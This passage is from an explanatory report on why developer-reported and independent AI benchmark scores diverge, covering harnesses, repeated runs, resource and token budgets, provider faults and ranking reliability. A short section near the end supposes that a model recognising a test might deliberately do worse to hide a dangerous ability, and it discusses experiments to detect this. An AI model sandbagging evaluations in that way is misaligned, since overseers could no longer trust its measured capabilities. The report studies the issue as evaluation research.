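To find the other tools, Mavrin gave 651 pieces of reasoning from earlier runs to gpt-oss-20b, without defining any tools, and recorded what it tried to call. He also asked the model directly. It named more than 170 tools, most of them made up, so he kept only those it both described and called. These were tools for listing, searching, reading and editing files, and one for running commands.

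The second repair was to the message format. OpenAI had trained the model on its own format, Harmony, which separates reasoning, tool calls and final answers into channels. Common serving software converts this to a more widely used format, which can distort the model's output, so Mavrin wrote a harness that skips the conversion. He also found that the model called tools reliably only after he moved their definitions from the message where OpenAI's documentation puts them to another.

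With both repairs, the model solved 60.4% of SWE-bench Verified at its high reasoning setting, compared with the 60.7% OpenAI reported. At the medium setting, it solved 53.3%, compared with OpenAI's 53.2%. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, it scored 91.7% with tools, compared with OpenAI's 90.4%.

These results are close, but the 95% intervals extend about 4 points to either side, so there could still be a modest difference. The task sets also differed slightly, because OpenAI again ran only 477 of the SWE-bench tasks, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), while Mavrin ran all 500. His 60.4% could correspond to anything from 58.5% to 63.3% on OpenAI's subset, depending on how the model did on the other 23 tasks.

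Mavrin also knew the scores he was trying to reach, and someone who keeps repairing a harness until it hits a known target will tend to stop there. He also made some of the remaining choices himself. At the high setting, for example, he restarted runs in which the model had run out of room for text until it produced a final answer, and OpenAI may have handled such runs differently. However, he based the repairs on the model's behaviour, and one harness matched three separate scores, which would be hard to achieve by adjustment alone.

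### Wider collections, larger gaps

Studies that gather many scores from public sources find much less agreement. *Close, But How Close?* (2026), a project by Sam Donahue at SPAR, a fellowship programme for AI safety research, combined three collections. These were 2,315 developer-reported scores from LLM Stats, 5,031 scores from Artificial Analysis's own tests, and 353 scores from Epoch AI's database, about half of them from developers. Most benchmarks appeared in only one collection, and the combined data contained 194 usable pairs of a developer's score and an outsider's score for the same model and benchmark.

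According to SPAR's *How We Built This*, a language model did much of the matching. It grouped the different names that the collections used for each model and benchmark. If its confidence in a match was below 0.85, it repeated the judgement three times, and the match was manually reviewed or rejected if the results disagreed. Each pair was then graded gold if the model, benchmark version and testing method all matched, silver if one of these was uncertain, or bronze if the methods were explicitly different.

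Across 194 pairs, the developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average than those from independent runs, with a 95% interval from 3.5 to 6.6. That interval implies a standard deviation of roughly 11 points, so the gap varied widely from pair to pair. The methodology notes give one example, a model with scores of 83.7% and 83.5% on GPQA Diamond, and describe its 0.2-point gap as typical of the overall mean. That cannot be right if the mean is 5.0, the figure in both of the project's summaries.

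The project found no significant difference between American and Chinese developers, although its two summaries give different p-values for the comparison, 0.29 and 0.13. Donahue's own audit of the method lists 27 problems, including arbitrary cut-offs for outliers and a tendency to select the reasoning versions of models. The same language model verified all the matches, so any bias it has could affect the whole dataset.

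The check on testing methods seems especially fragile. Where the collections record the settings, a fixed rule compares them, and where they don't, a language model decides whether the methods match. *Evaluation Cards*, by Reuel and colleagues, found that developers rarely publish their settings, so the language model may have had little information in many cases. Some of the 5 points may come from differences in conditions that it couldn't detect.

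Reuel and colleagues' own audit found similar disagreement, with scores diverging in 51.9% of the cases where several organisations had reported the same measure. Only 7.2% of all pairs with more than one reporting party showed such a divergence, probably because many of those pairs have no measure in common and so could not be compared.

Much of the audit's evidence comes from *Every Eval Ever*, a public database maintained by Batzner and colleagues. By May 2026 it held more than 200,000 results for about 22,000 models, drawn from 31 reporting formats. When contributors report different scores for the same model, the maintainers don't decide between them but keep both records, along with whatever is known about how each score was produced. Contributors can also attach a file with the model's answer to every question, which would allow the paired comparisons that can't be made from total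 scores alone.

### How close agreement and wide divergence can both be true

Epoch AI and Mavrin each controlled one side of the comparison. Epoch AI ran every model itself on a test with one-letter answers, and Mavrin adjusted the conditions until they resembled OpenAI's. Reuel and colleagues used scores that organisations had already published, whether or not anyone had tried to match the conditions. Organisations that did not coordinate will often have used different prompts, settings and harnesses.

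The 51.9% counts divergence in either direction between any organisations, including two outsiders, so it also doesn't measure exaggeration by developers. For example, GPT-5's scores on the mathematics test MATH-500 range from 84.7% to 98.9%. Developer exaggeration doesn't explain this gap, because the lower score comes from LLM Stats, a site that collects developers' numbers, and the higher one comes from Artificial Analysis.

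Some apparent disagreements may come from comparing scores for different models or benchmarks. When Reuel and colleagues checked a sample of their automatic name matching by hand, it was right for 98.3% of models but only 77.4% of benchmarks. In their most striking example, one organisation reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and another reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, so the organisations may have tested different models.

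Chance accounts for another share of the gaps, because the audit applies the same threshold to short and long tests. If a model averages 80% on AIME 2025, which has 30 problems, two independent runs will differ by more than 5 points about half the time. On GPQA Diamond, a longer test, two runs of a model that averages 85% would differ by that much only about one time in twenty.

The two broad studies are fairly consistent with each other. If Donahue's gaps followed a normal distribution with a mean of 5 points and a standard deviation of 11, about two thirds of them would exceed 5 points in either direction, which is not far from the half found in the audit. This is only a rough check, because the gaps are skewed and the two studies share some of their sources. Epoch AI's and Mavrin's results show that an outsider can often reproduce a developer's score under similar conditions. The broad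 studies are the better guide to how far apart two published scores may be when the reader doesn't know how either party ran the test.

### Rivals' scores in release reports

Developers also publish scores for other companies' models, usually in a table beside their own. Most readers see these comparisons first, and they tend to rest on less evidence than the developer's own score. Türkoğlu found that developers had rerun their rivals' models under one setup in only 8 of 40 technical reports. The 40 were a random sample, stratified by year, of 64 reports linked from the documentation of a popular software library. Two AI models from different companies coded each report, a script checked that their quotations were real, and a third model settled disagreements. The two coders agreed well on whether developers had rerun rivals' models or copied their scores, but a real quotation can still be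 misread, so the count is probably approximate.

Testing models by different methods can make a comparison table favour the newest one, even if every number is correct. When OpenAI released GPT-4o, it reported a score of 88.7% on MMLU, with the model reasoning step by step before answering. The rival models in the comparison had answered without that step. GPT-4o scored 87.2% under the rivals' method, according to Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, which also notes that OpenAI disclosed the difference in methods in a caption. The 1.5-point difference in GPT-4o's scores is larger than the average gap in Epoch AI's table.

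The scores a developer reports for rivals' models can also change after publication. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared successive versions of the post in which OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September. A score for Fable 5.1, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, was 87.8% in the early afternoon, 78% three hours later and 83% the next day. The score for OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol went from 83% to 80.5% and back. Astra's score on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 rose from 98.6% in a draft for journalists to 99.99% in the live post.

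OpenAI told Fortune that it always verifies scores before publication and that adjustments between a draft and the final version are normal. This may explain the ARC-AGI-3 figure, for which the company also pointed to an independent result of 99.9%, but not why a competitor's score changed twice after publication. Two versions of the same post differed by almost 10 points, so anyone copying the table into a database that afternoon could have recorded either figure.

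### Publishing the best of several attempts

So far chance has been a nuisance that pushes scores up as often as down. This changes if a tester runs a model several times and publishes the highest score. Suppose there are $H$ attempts on the same $M$ questions, all equally good in the long run. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, per question, of the part of the mark that varies between attempts, each score has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{M}$. The best of them exceeds the long-run average by roughly

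$$\text{inflation} \approx \sigma\,\frac{\sqrt{2\ln H}}{\sqrt{M}}$$

The factor $\sqrt{2\ln H}$ approximates how many standard deviations the highest of $H$ independent, normally distributed scores lies above their mean. It is too large when $H$ is small, so the table also gives the exact expectation. The table is for a model with 85% accuracy on GPQA Diamond and uses Wang's approximation from the previous section, under which luck between runs makes up half the variance and $\sigma$ is about 0.25.

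| Attempts | Rough formula | Exact expectation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 points | 1.0 points |
| 5 | 3.2 points | 2.1 points |
| 10 | 3.9 points | 2.8 points |
| 100 | 5.4 points | 4.5 points |

Publishing the better of two runs would therefore add about 1 point, close to the mean gap in Epoch AI's comparison. Even this little selection could produce a gap of that size, and it would be undetectable in any single comparison in the table, though this doesn't show that any developer did it. The inflation grows slowly with the number of attempts, halves with four times as many questions, and disappears if the tester reports the average of all the runs.

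An independent rerun exposes this kind of inflation because its score has not been selected in the same way and will be lower on average. Training contamination, by contrast, would raise both scores.

Selecting the best score distorts results more when the attempts use different prompts. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) study the winner's curse, in which the candidate with the highest observed score has usually been lucky as well as good. In their simulations, the overstatement grew with the number of candidates. They then used two automatic methods to search for better prompts for eleven open-weight models on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro. Each search produced a shortlist of prompts. The winning prompt's score on the questions used to pick it exceeded the reference value by between 1.0 and 3.1 points on average, depending on the subject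 and the search method. In one of the four combinations of subject and method, comparing the winner's score with the default prompt's correctly showed whether the search had helped in only 21 of 44 cases.

These figures probably overstate the winner's curse. They are measured against the expected score of a rule that picks a prompt at random from the shortlist, slightly favouring better prompts. At the setting the researchers used, the rule would pick between two prompts scoring 30% and 40% with probabilities of about 47.5% and 52.5%, so its expected score is close to the shortlist's average. Some of the winner's advantage over that average is real, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the measured bias can include differences between reporting rules.

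Another of their methods makes a rough correction by repeatedly picking the winner on one part of the questions and scoring it on the rest, which removes the reward for luck. Its results are 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than the simple winner's score in all four combinations, so less than a point seems a fairer estimate of the gain from reusing the questions. That is small compared with the gaps in the broad studies, although a developer who tried many more prompts on a shorter test could gain more.

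A developer can also select the conditions. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had answered over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, compared with about 2% for the next-best model. The company's research chief attributed the result to "aggressive test-time compute settings", which let the model do far more computing per problem than usual. Independent testing later gave a lower score, and BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* describes the original figure as likely an upper bound. The gap did not come from luck, so more runs at the high setting wouldn't have closed it.

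Developers also choose which benchmark results to publish. If a developer leaves out a poor result, no pair exists for that benchmark, so studies of matched pairs will miss the omission. These studies can also do little with results that only the developer has reported. Reuel and colleagues found that such results made up 15.1% of those on agent benchmarks and 12.5% on general ones, but only 0.8% on safety benchmarks.

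### Outside scores that are too low

Developers can reasonably reply that a gap between their score and an outsider's may mean the outsider failed to draw out what the model can do, which is known as under-elicitation. The most striking case here is gpt-oss-120b, the larger gpt-oss model. OpenAI reported that it solved 62.4% of SWE-bench Verified, but it scores 26% on the benchmark's official leaderboard. Mistral reported 68% for its coding model Devstral Small 2, which scores 56.4% on the same leaderboard.

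Mavrin attributes the 36-point gap for gpt-oss-120b to the leaderboard's generic harness, which lacked the tools the model expected and converted its messages. He demonstrated the fix only on the smaller model, so his explanation for the larger one is an inference, though the 860 calls to a missing tool support it strongly. If he is right, the independent score was the misleading measure of what the model could do.

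Mistakes in a test setup are also more likely to lower a score than to raise it. A missing tool, a truncated answer or a garbled message lowers the score, while only a few kinds of fault, such as a leaked answer or an overly generous grader, raise it. An outsider who knows less about a model than its developer does will therefore tend to underestimate it, even if the developer is entirely honest. This may explain some of Donahue's 5-point average, but it's impossible to tell how much from the totals alone.

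The same problem affects the tables in release reports. A developer that retests its rivals' models under one setup, as in the 8 reports in Türkoğlu's sample, has probably chosen a setup that suits its own model. The rivals' scores may then be too low even though the conditions are nominally the same. Copying the rivals' published scores avoids this but brings back the differences in method.

Under-elicitation is a weak defence if nobody can test it, because a developer that keeps its harness secret can always say that the outsider's was inferior. Mavrin could test the claim because the model's weights were public and he was willing to reverse-engineer its tools. This is impossible or far harder with a closed model. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that independent organisations, which already run some safety evaluations for developers, should test every benchmark score in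 a model release. They could run each model on the developer's harness to check the developer's claim and on a standard harness to compare the model with others, then publish both scores.

Which score matters more depends on the decision. Someone who wants to know whether a model could do something dangerous when used by experts should give more weight to the higher score, if it was honestly obtained. A programmer who plans to use gpt-oss-120b in an off-the-shelf coding tool may see performance closer to the 26%.

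## Experiments that change one test condition at a time

Mavrin repaired both the tools and the message format before his scores for gpt-oss-20b matched OpenAI's, so the match doesn't show how much each repair contributed. A controlled experiment can measure each repair's effect separately. The tester keeps the model and the tasks the same, changes one condition and compares the results question by question. Any difference too large to be due to chance must then come from that condition.

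The tester also has to repeat the runs, because an agent's score varies even when the test conditions stay the same. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two harnesses. A score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked, and its standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the scores from two runs under identical conditions will differ by up to about 4 points 95% of the time. Averaging four runs under each condition halves that figure.

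On short tests, it is harder to tell the effect of a changed condition from random variation. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares four harnesses on 15 customer-service tasks, and the largest effect on any model was 26.7 points, or four tasks. In a rerun with exactly the same settings, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 73.3% to 86.7%, a difference of two tasks.

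### Marking old answers again and generating new ones

Berriche and colleagues applied this method to eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions in 23 tasks. They tested ten models, four of them specialised in cybersecurity. They describe a benchmark score as the output of a pipeline, and they first rebuilt each benchmark's pipeline from its documentation and released code. This was difficult because the documentation left out 36 of the 72 settings (nine per benchmark) and disagreed with the released materials on another 8. They then varied one setting at a time wherever they could.

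The audit found 15 recurring failure modes, which are features of the procedure that can change a score when the model's ability hasn't changed. They occur at every stage, from wrong reference answers to totals that combine incompatible measures. Some of the experiments needed only stored answers, while others needed new answers.

Rescoring a model's stored answers changes only the marking. On RedSage-Bench, the model Primus-Merged scored 0.3% under a rule that required an exact match with the reference answer and 80.0% under a rule that checked only how the response began. In one task from CTI-Bench, the marking program could read only 2 of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers, and both were right. Gemma-4's score is therefore 100% if unreadable answers are left out and 0.2% if they are counted as wrong.

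Rescoring can also show how hardware affects scores. Some benchmarks ask an agent to make a program run faster, so the score depends on timing. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran the reference solutions from three of these benchmarks three times on each of four types of cloud machine. The solutions that met their benchmark's own standard in all 12 runs were 411 of 498 in SWE-fficiency, 39 of 102 in GSO and 11 of 140 in SWE-Perf. The typical SWE-Perf solution changed the running time by 0.03%, so a small shift in timing could cancel the improvement.

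Experiments that need new answers from the model also pick up variation between runs, but some effects are too large for this to matter. SecEval limits answers to five tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write), but the Azure service that Berriche and colleagues used for GPT-5.4 rejects limits below 16, so all 2,189 requests failed. The model still scored 0.3%, because the marking program counted stray letters in the error messages as answers. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

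In the audit, the generation setting with the largest effect was the one in RedSage-Bench that ends a model's output at the first line break. Qwen3.6 reasons before it answers, so it reached a line break before answering and scored zero. It scored 85.9% after Berriche and colleagues removed the stop setting, raised the length limit from 100 tokens to 2,048, and removed the reasoning from the output before marking. They attribute the whole gain to the stop setting. That setting was enough to cause the zero, but removing it alone might not have recovered the full 85.9 points.

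These extreme results come from pipelines that had effectively stopped working for a particular model. Typical effects were smaller. Among the models affected, changing the rule for finding the answer moved scores by a median of 1.3 points, and switching between reading a written answer and comparing the probabilities of the options moved them by 2.8. Smaller errors may cause more trouble in practice, because a tester will look for a bug when a leading model scores 0.3% but probably not when it scores 3 points too low.

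Berriche and colleagues also ran all the models through a common harness that standardised the nine settings. All of the ten models except GPT-5.4 moved by at least three ranks on at least one benchmark. Because many settings changed together, this comparison shows how much the pipelines matter overall but can't identify which settings caused the changes in rank.

### Prompts and harnesses

Prompt wording now seems to matter little on simple tests. Epoch AI's scores for gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond ranged from 74% to 80%, but the difference was not significant, and repeated runs of a single setup varied about as much. Developers' GPQA Diamond scores also closely match Epoch AI's. Wording can still matter when a prompt confuses a model about the format. CyberMetric's prompt contains the placeholder "ANSWER: X", and four of the ten models in the cybersecurity audit copied it, continued the instructions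 or mostly wrote nothing. Removing the placeholder restored valid answers.

For agents, the harness matters much more. Epoch AI calls it the biggest single influence on agent results and reports that switching it changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* says the comparison covered three harnesses, with scores between about 55% and 72%.

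The public leaderboard for SWE-bench shows a similar spread. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) finds that one model's scores under different harnesses typically span 15.6 points, compared with 5.4 for repeat submissions of the same model and harness. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because the submitters chose which models and harnesses to combine and submitted them at different times. The name of a harness also doesn't fully specify the test condition. Three submissions of one harness with the same model solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 problems, presumably in part because the harness's makers kept changing it.

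A better harness usually gives a model useful tools or a better memory. It could also pass answers to the model, and only records of the runs can rule that out.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and compares the number of actions it takes with the number people needed. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 on two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for each level of reasoning effort:

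| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The widely quoted figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best results on each harness and come from different effort levels. The gap between the harnesses is 35.9 points at the maximum level and 80.5 at the low level, so the effect of the harness depends on the reasoning effort. Changing one condition at a time can miss this kind of dependence, because it measures the effect of a condition only at the values where the tester held the others. Finding out how two conditions interact requires testing them in combination, as in this table.

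The adapter makes two changes at once, keeping the reasoning and condensing the history. OpenAI had already tried the same changes on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model kept having to work out the game again. OpenAI had an interest in the result and ran the test itself, but ARC Prize's later figures for Astra also show a gain. Neither set of figures shows how much each change contributes.

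ARC Prize treats the Standard harness score as a comparison of models under common conditions, and the adapter score as a measure of what a model can do with its developer's own tools. It expects a future artificial general intelligence to be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. OpenAI recommends testing with the developer's tools even when comparing models, because it trains and deploys its own models with them.

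Both positions seem reasonable, but common conditions may not handicap every model equally. A model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning probably loses more when a harness discards that reasoning than a model that usually takes notes. A score obtained with the developer's tools can only be compared with the scores of rivals that had their own developers' tools or something equivalent. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Nvidia built a harness that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. So although Astra's 99.9% is good evidence of what Astra can do, it is poor evidence of a lead over Opus 5.

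Much of the coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. The Next Web acknowledges that it made this comparison too. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over 7.8%.

### Memory, time and token budgets

When an agent runs programs, the computer's resource limits also affect the agent's score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks with recommended memory and processing power for each. Anthropic kept the model, harness and tasks the same and tried six levels of resources. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no cap than at the strictest level, where the system shut down a task's container as soon as it exceeded the recommendation.

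Extra memory made the test more stable up to three times the recommendation, and beyond that it also made the test easier. When Anthropic raised the cap to three times the recommendation, infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the success rate changed by no more than noise, because most of the runs that no longer crashed failed anyway. Removing the cap cut infrastructure failures by another 1.6 percentage points and raised the success rate by almost 4. Fewer crashes can't explain a gain that large. The agents were now solving tasks in ways that the cap had ruled out, such as by installing large software packages.

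In a similar experiment that ran each of 227 SWE-bench problems ten times, providing five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points on agent benchmarks unless the testers have documented and matched their configurations. The company tested mainly its own models and says it hasn't rigorously checked the trend on others. The makers of Terminal-Bench have since used Anthropic's method to set limits on time, processing power and memory for version 4.0. They say this version produces fewer timeouts than version 3.0.

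Researchers have studied time limits less. Anthropic noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but it did not measure this effect. If slow responses use up a task's time limit, heavy traffic could lower a score even if the model's responses were the same. Running the test at several times on several days would average out some of this variation.

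The evidence on token budgets is clearer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, ran six models on five benchmarks with one harness and far larger budgets than usual. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget from its usual level (or the top of its usual range) to the extended one.

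| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two software benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, were run with less than double their usual token budgets, so their small gains don't show that tokens matter less for programming. HealthBench, a medical test, is a better example of a benchmark where more tokens barely help. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models.

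The study also let models submit up to 999 answers per attempt and gave credit if any of them was right. In half the attempts, the model learned after each submission whether it was correct. Repeated submissions added 25.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Such feedback would count as assistance under most exam rules, so these scores measure what a model can achieve with generous help and aren't comparable with ordinary published results.

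McFadyen and colleagues recorded how many tokens each attempt had used when it first succeeded, then calculated how many attempts would have succeeded within any smaller limit, so they did not need a new run for every budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) applies lower budgets to stored runs of cybersecurity agents in the same way. This method uses rescoring to test a condition that normally needs new runs, and it is exact only if the model would have behaved the same way under the smaller limit.

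A small experiment in *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) bears on that assumption. It doubled the real limit from 115,000 to 230,000 tokens but left the instructions saying 115,000. Successes on two tasks rose from 1 of 8 to 4 of 4, so raising the enforced limit caused the improvement. In another comparison, the agent succeeded in 12 of 16 runs when it saw a running count of its remaining tokens and in 14 of 24 when it didn't. That difference is not significant, though so few runs could easily miss a real one. The agent did use the count to stop in time, so its behaviour depended partly on what it knew about the budget.

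A model may also hit the token limit on tasks it would fail even with a higher limit. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that hit a limit of 2.5 million tokens on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Doubling the limit had almost no effect. The model seems to have been using its tokens unproductively, which the testers could learn only by changing the limit.

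### Whether the provider serves the model it names

A tester who reaches a model through another company's servers may be testing a slightly different model from the one intended. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers, averaging four runs for each and keeping everything else the same. Every model's score varied by provider. GLM-4.6's scores ranged from around 80% to below 40%, according to The Decoder's reading of the chart.

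Most of the faults Epoch AI identified were mundane. Some providers rejected requests because too many had arrived, and others returned empty or truncated answers. Some enforced a lower length limit than they advertised. A few answers timed out after ten minutes or repeated the same passage until they reached the length limit. Newer models fared worse than established ones, which is a problem because demand for independent scores is greatest just after a release.

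Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as wrong if it still failed. It doesn't normally do this for the scores it publishes, but here it wanted to measure the providers. The 40-point gap for GLM-4.6 therefore reflects unreliable service as well as worse answers, and a tester who kept retrying would probably find a smaller gap. The interface used to connect to a provider can also affect scores. The developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark, between its own interface and the common standard one.

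Error messages and empty answers are visible, but a provider might also serve a compressed version of a model, or one with a faulty template, whose fluent answers differ slightly from the original's. In 2024, Gao and colleagues proposed checking for this by comparing samples of the provider's output with samples from a reference copy. Because generation is random, even two identical copies will give different answers to the same prompt, so the test has to compare the distributions of answers rather than individual ones.

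A standard statistic for such comparisons, the squared maximum mean discrepancy, starts from a measure $k$ of how similar two texts are. With $x$ for answers from the reference copy and $y$ for answers from the provider, it is

$$D = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

where each bar is an average over pairs of different answers to the same prompt. If the provider serves the same model with the same settings, an answer from the provider resembles a reference answer as much as two reference answers resemble each other, and $D$ is close to zero. Suppose the average similarity is 0.60 within each source but only 0.52 between them. Then $D$ is $0.60 + 0.60 - 1.04 = 0.16$. To judge whether chance could produce this, the tester pools the answers to each prompt, shuffles the labels "reference" and "provider" many times and recalculates $D$. If only 1% of the shuffles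 give 0.16 or more, the two sources probably differ.

The result doesn't show why the two copies differ or whether the difference affects the score. The test could detect a harmless effect of different hardware if it uses enough samples. It could also miss harmful compression if it uses too few, so a pass doesn't prove that the model is the right one. A tester who cares about the score should also run the benchmark on both copies and test whether their scores are equivalent within a margin.

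The main practical obstacle is the need for a reference copy. Epoch AI notes that methods for detecting compression and deployment faults require a correctly configured local copy, and some also require knowledge of the provider's software and control of its random seed. Comparing distributions removes the need to match seeds but still requires the copy. Nobody outside the developer has one for a closed model, although a tester can still compare two providers, or one provider in different weeks. Even then, the model on the server may not be the one that earned the published score. According to The Next Web, critics accused Meta in 2025 of reporting Llama 4 results from an internal version instead of the public one.

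### Models that recognise a test

A model could also perform differently because it recognises that it is taking a test. It might work harder, or deliberately do worse on tasks that would reveal a dangerous ability. The experiments by Epoch AI, Anthropic, and McFadyen and colleagues varied other conditions, so their results can't show whether this happens.

To test whether a model scores differently when it recognises a test, an experimenter would give it equivalent tasks in two forms, one that looks like a benchmark and one that looks like ordinary work. It is difficult to change the appearance without changing the task. Removing a list of answer options, for example, makes a question look less like part of an exam but also makes it harder. A set of control tasks, on which the model has no reason to behave differently, would help to separate the effect of appearance from the effect of changing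 the task. If a model mentions in its reasoning that it is being tested, it has recognised the test, but its score may not have changed as a result.

Recognition would also be hard to detect by comparing supervised and unsupervised scores. If a model recognises a famous benchmark in both runs and reacts the same way, the effect cancels out, as it does with training contamination.

### Whether rankings survive better than scores

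Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist whom Quanta Magazine interviewed about his new book on benchmarks, thinks that rankings change less than scores when test conditions change. One reason to expect this is that a harness that adds ten points to every model's score doesn't change the models' order.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, make the argument precise. They treat the outcome of each run as a combination of effects from the model, the task, the harness and their interactions. For $t$ tasks and $h$ harnesses, the reliability of a ranking of models is

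$$R = \frac{V}{V + \dfrac{V_{\text{task}}}{t} + \dfrac{V_{\text{harness}}}{h} + \dfrac{V_{\text{rest}}}{t\,h}}$$

$V$ is the variance between models that persists across tasks and harnesses. $V_{\text{task}}$ reflects how much models differ in which tasks are hard for them, $V_{\text{harness}}$ reflects how much particular harnesses suit particular models, and $V_{\text{rest}}$ covers everything else. A value near 1 means the ranking would hold with other tasks and harnesses of the same kind, and a value near 0 means it probably wouldn't. The formula omits the effect a harness has on all models alike, because that effect can't change the ranking. That effect does count as error when the score itself matters. This means rankings can't be less reliable than scores within this framework, and Hardt's comparison partly follows from how the two reliabilities are calculated.

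Rankings can still be unreliable. Hardy and colleagues estimated the terms from public agent results on nine benchmarks. The reliability of the ranking was between 0.935 and 0.994 for fixed pairs of model and harness, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for models by themselves. The scores were even less reliable than the rankings on every benchmark, which supports Hardt's comparison. However, a ranking with a reliability of 0.148 is of little use. The estimates are also imprecise, because each benchmark had results from only two or three harnesses.

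Other evidence is more favourable to rankings. According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), Ndzomga tested 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks and found that rankings stayed stable, although predictions of the scores became less accurate. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) suggests that rankings stay stable because it is hard to build a harness good enough to lift a weak model above a much stronger one, and because harnesses tuned to one family of models may be a minority.

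*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) quotes results for two models that scored lower with a general-purpose harness than with a specialised one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68% to 34% and GPT-5 from 46% to 12%. Both lost 34 points, so the gap between them stayed at 22 points. But o4-mini lost nearly 48 points in the same comparison, about 14 more than either of them.

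*Coding Agents Have Converged* fits an equation to part of the SWE-bench leaderboard, treating each score as a model effect plus a harness effect. If the equation were exactly right, every harness would rank the models identically. It accounts for 98.9% of the variation in scores, but this is less impressive than it looks, because the equation has 16 adjustable parameters for only 20 scores and would account for about 79% on average even if the scores were random.

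The cybersecurity audit is the strongest evidence against stable rankings. Berriche and colleagues compared the original order of the ten models with their order under a common harness, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. The correlation was −0.47 on MMLU-CS, 0.03 on SecEval and between 0.42 and 0.73 on the other six benchmarks. Every shift of three or more ranks kept its direction in at least 97.7% of resampled question sets, so the choice of questions doesn't explain the changes in order.

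Much of the reordering probably came from pipelines that had failed for some models and not others. Gemma-4, whose answers one marking program could hardly parse, rose on every benchmark where its rank changed. The models' scores were also close together after the repairs, between 74% and 90% on the 100 questions of MMLU-CS. Hardt's view is more plausible when harnesses work properly and models' scores are far apart. But a reader who sees only the published ranking can't tell whether the pipeline worked for every model.

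Test conditions can change how models rank even when the pipeline works and every model answers normally. Chen and colleagues rescored eight public submissions to SWE-fficiency with a limit on the penalty for very slow programs. This reversed 8 of the 28 head-to-head comparisons, although the submissions were the same. Token budgets may have a similar effect. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets, while the two oldest stopped improving earlier on FrontierMath. A small budget would then understate the newer models' lead.

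Running the same models on more harnesses would test a doubtful ranking better than adding more tasks. In the formula, adding tasks reduces only the terms that contain $t$, so the mismatch between particular models and particular harnesses remains. Hardy and colleagues calculate that an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

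## Detecting earlier exposure to the questions from score patterns

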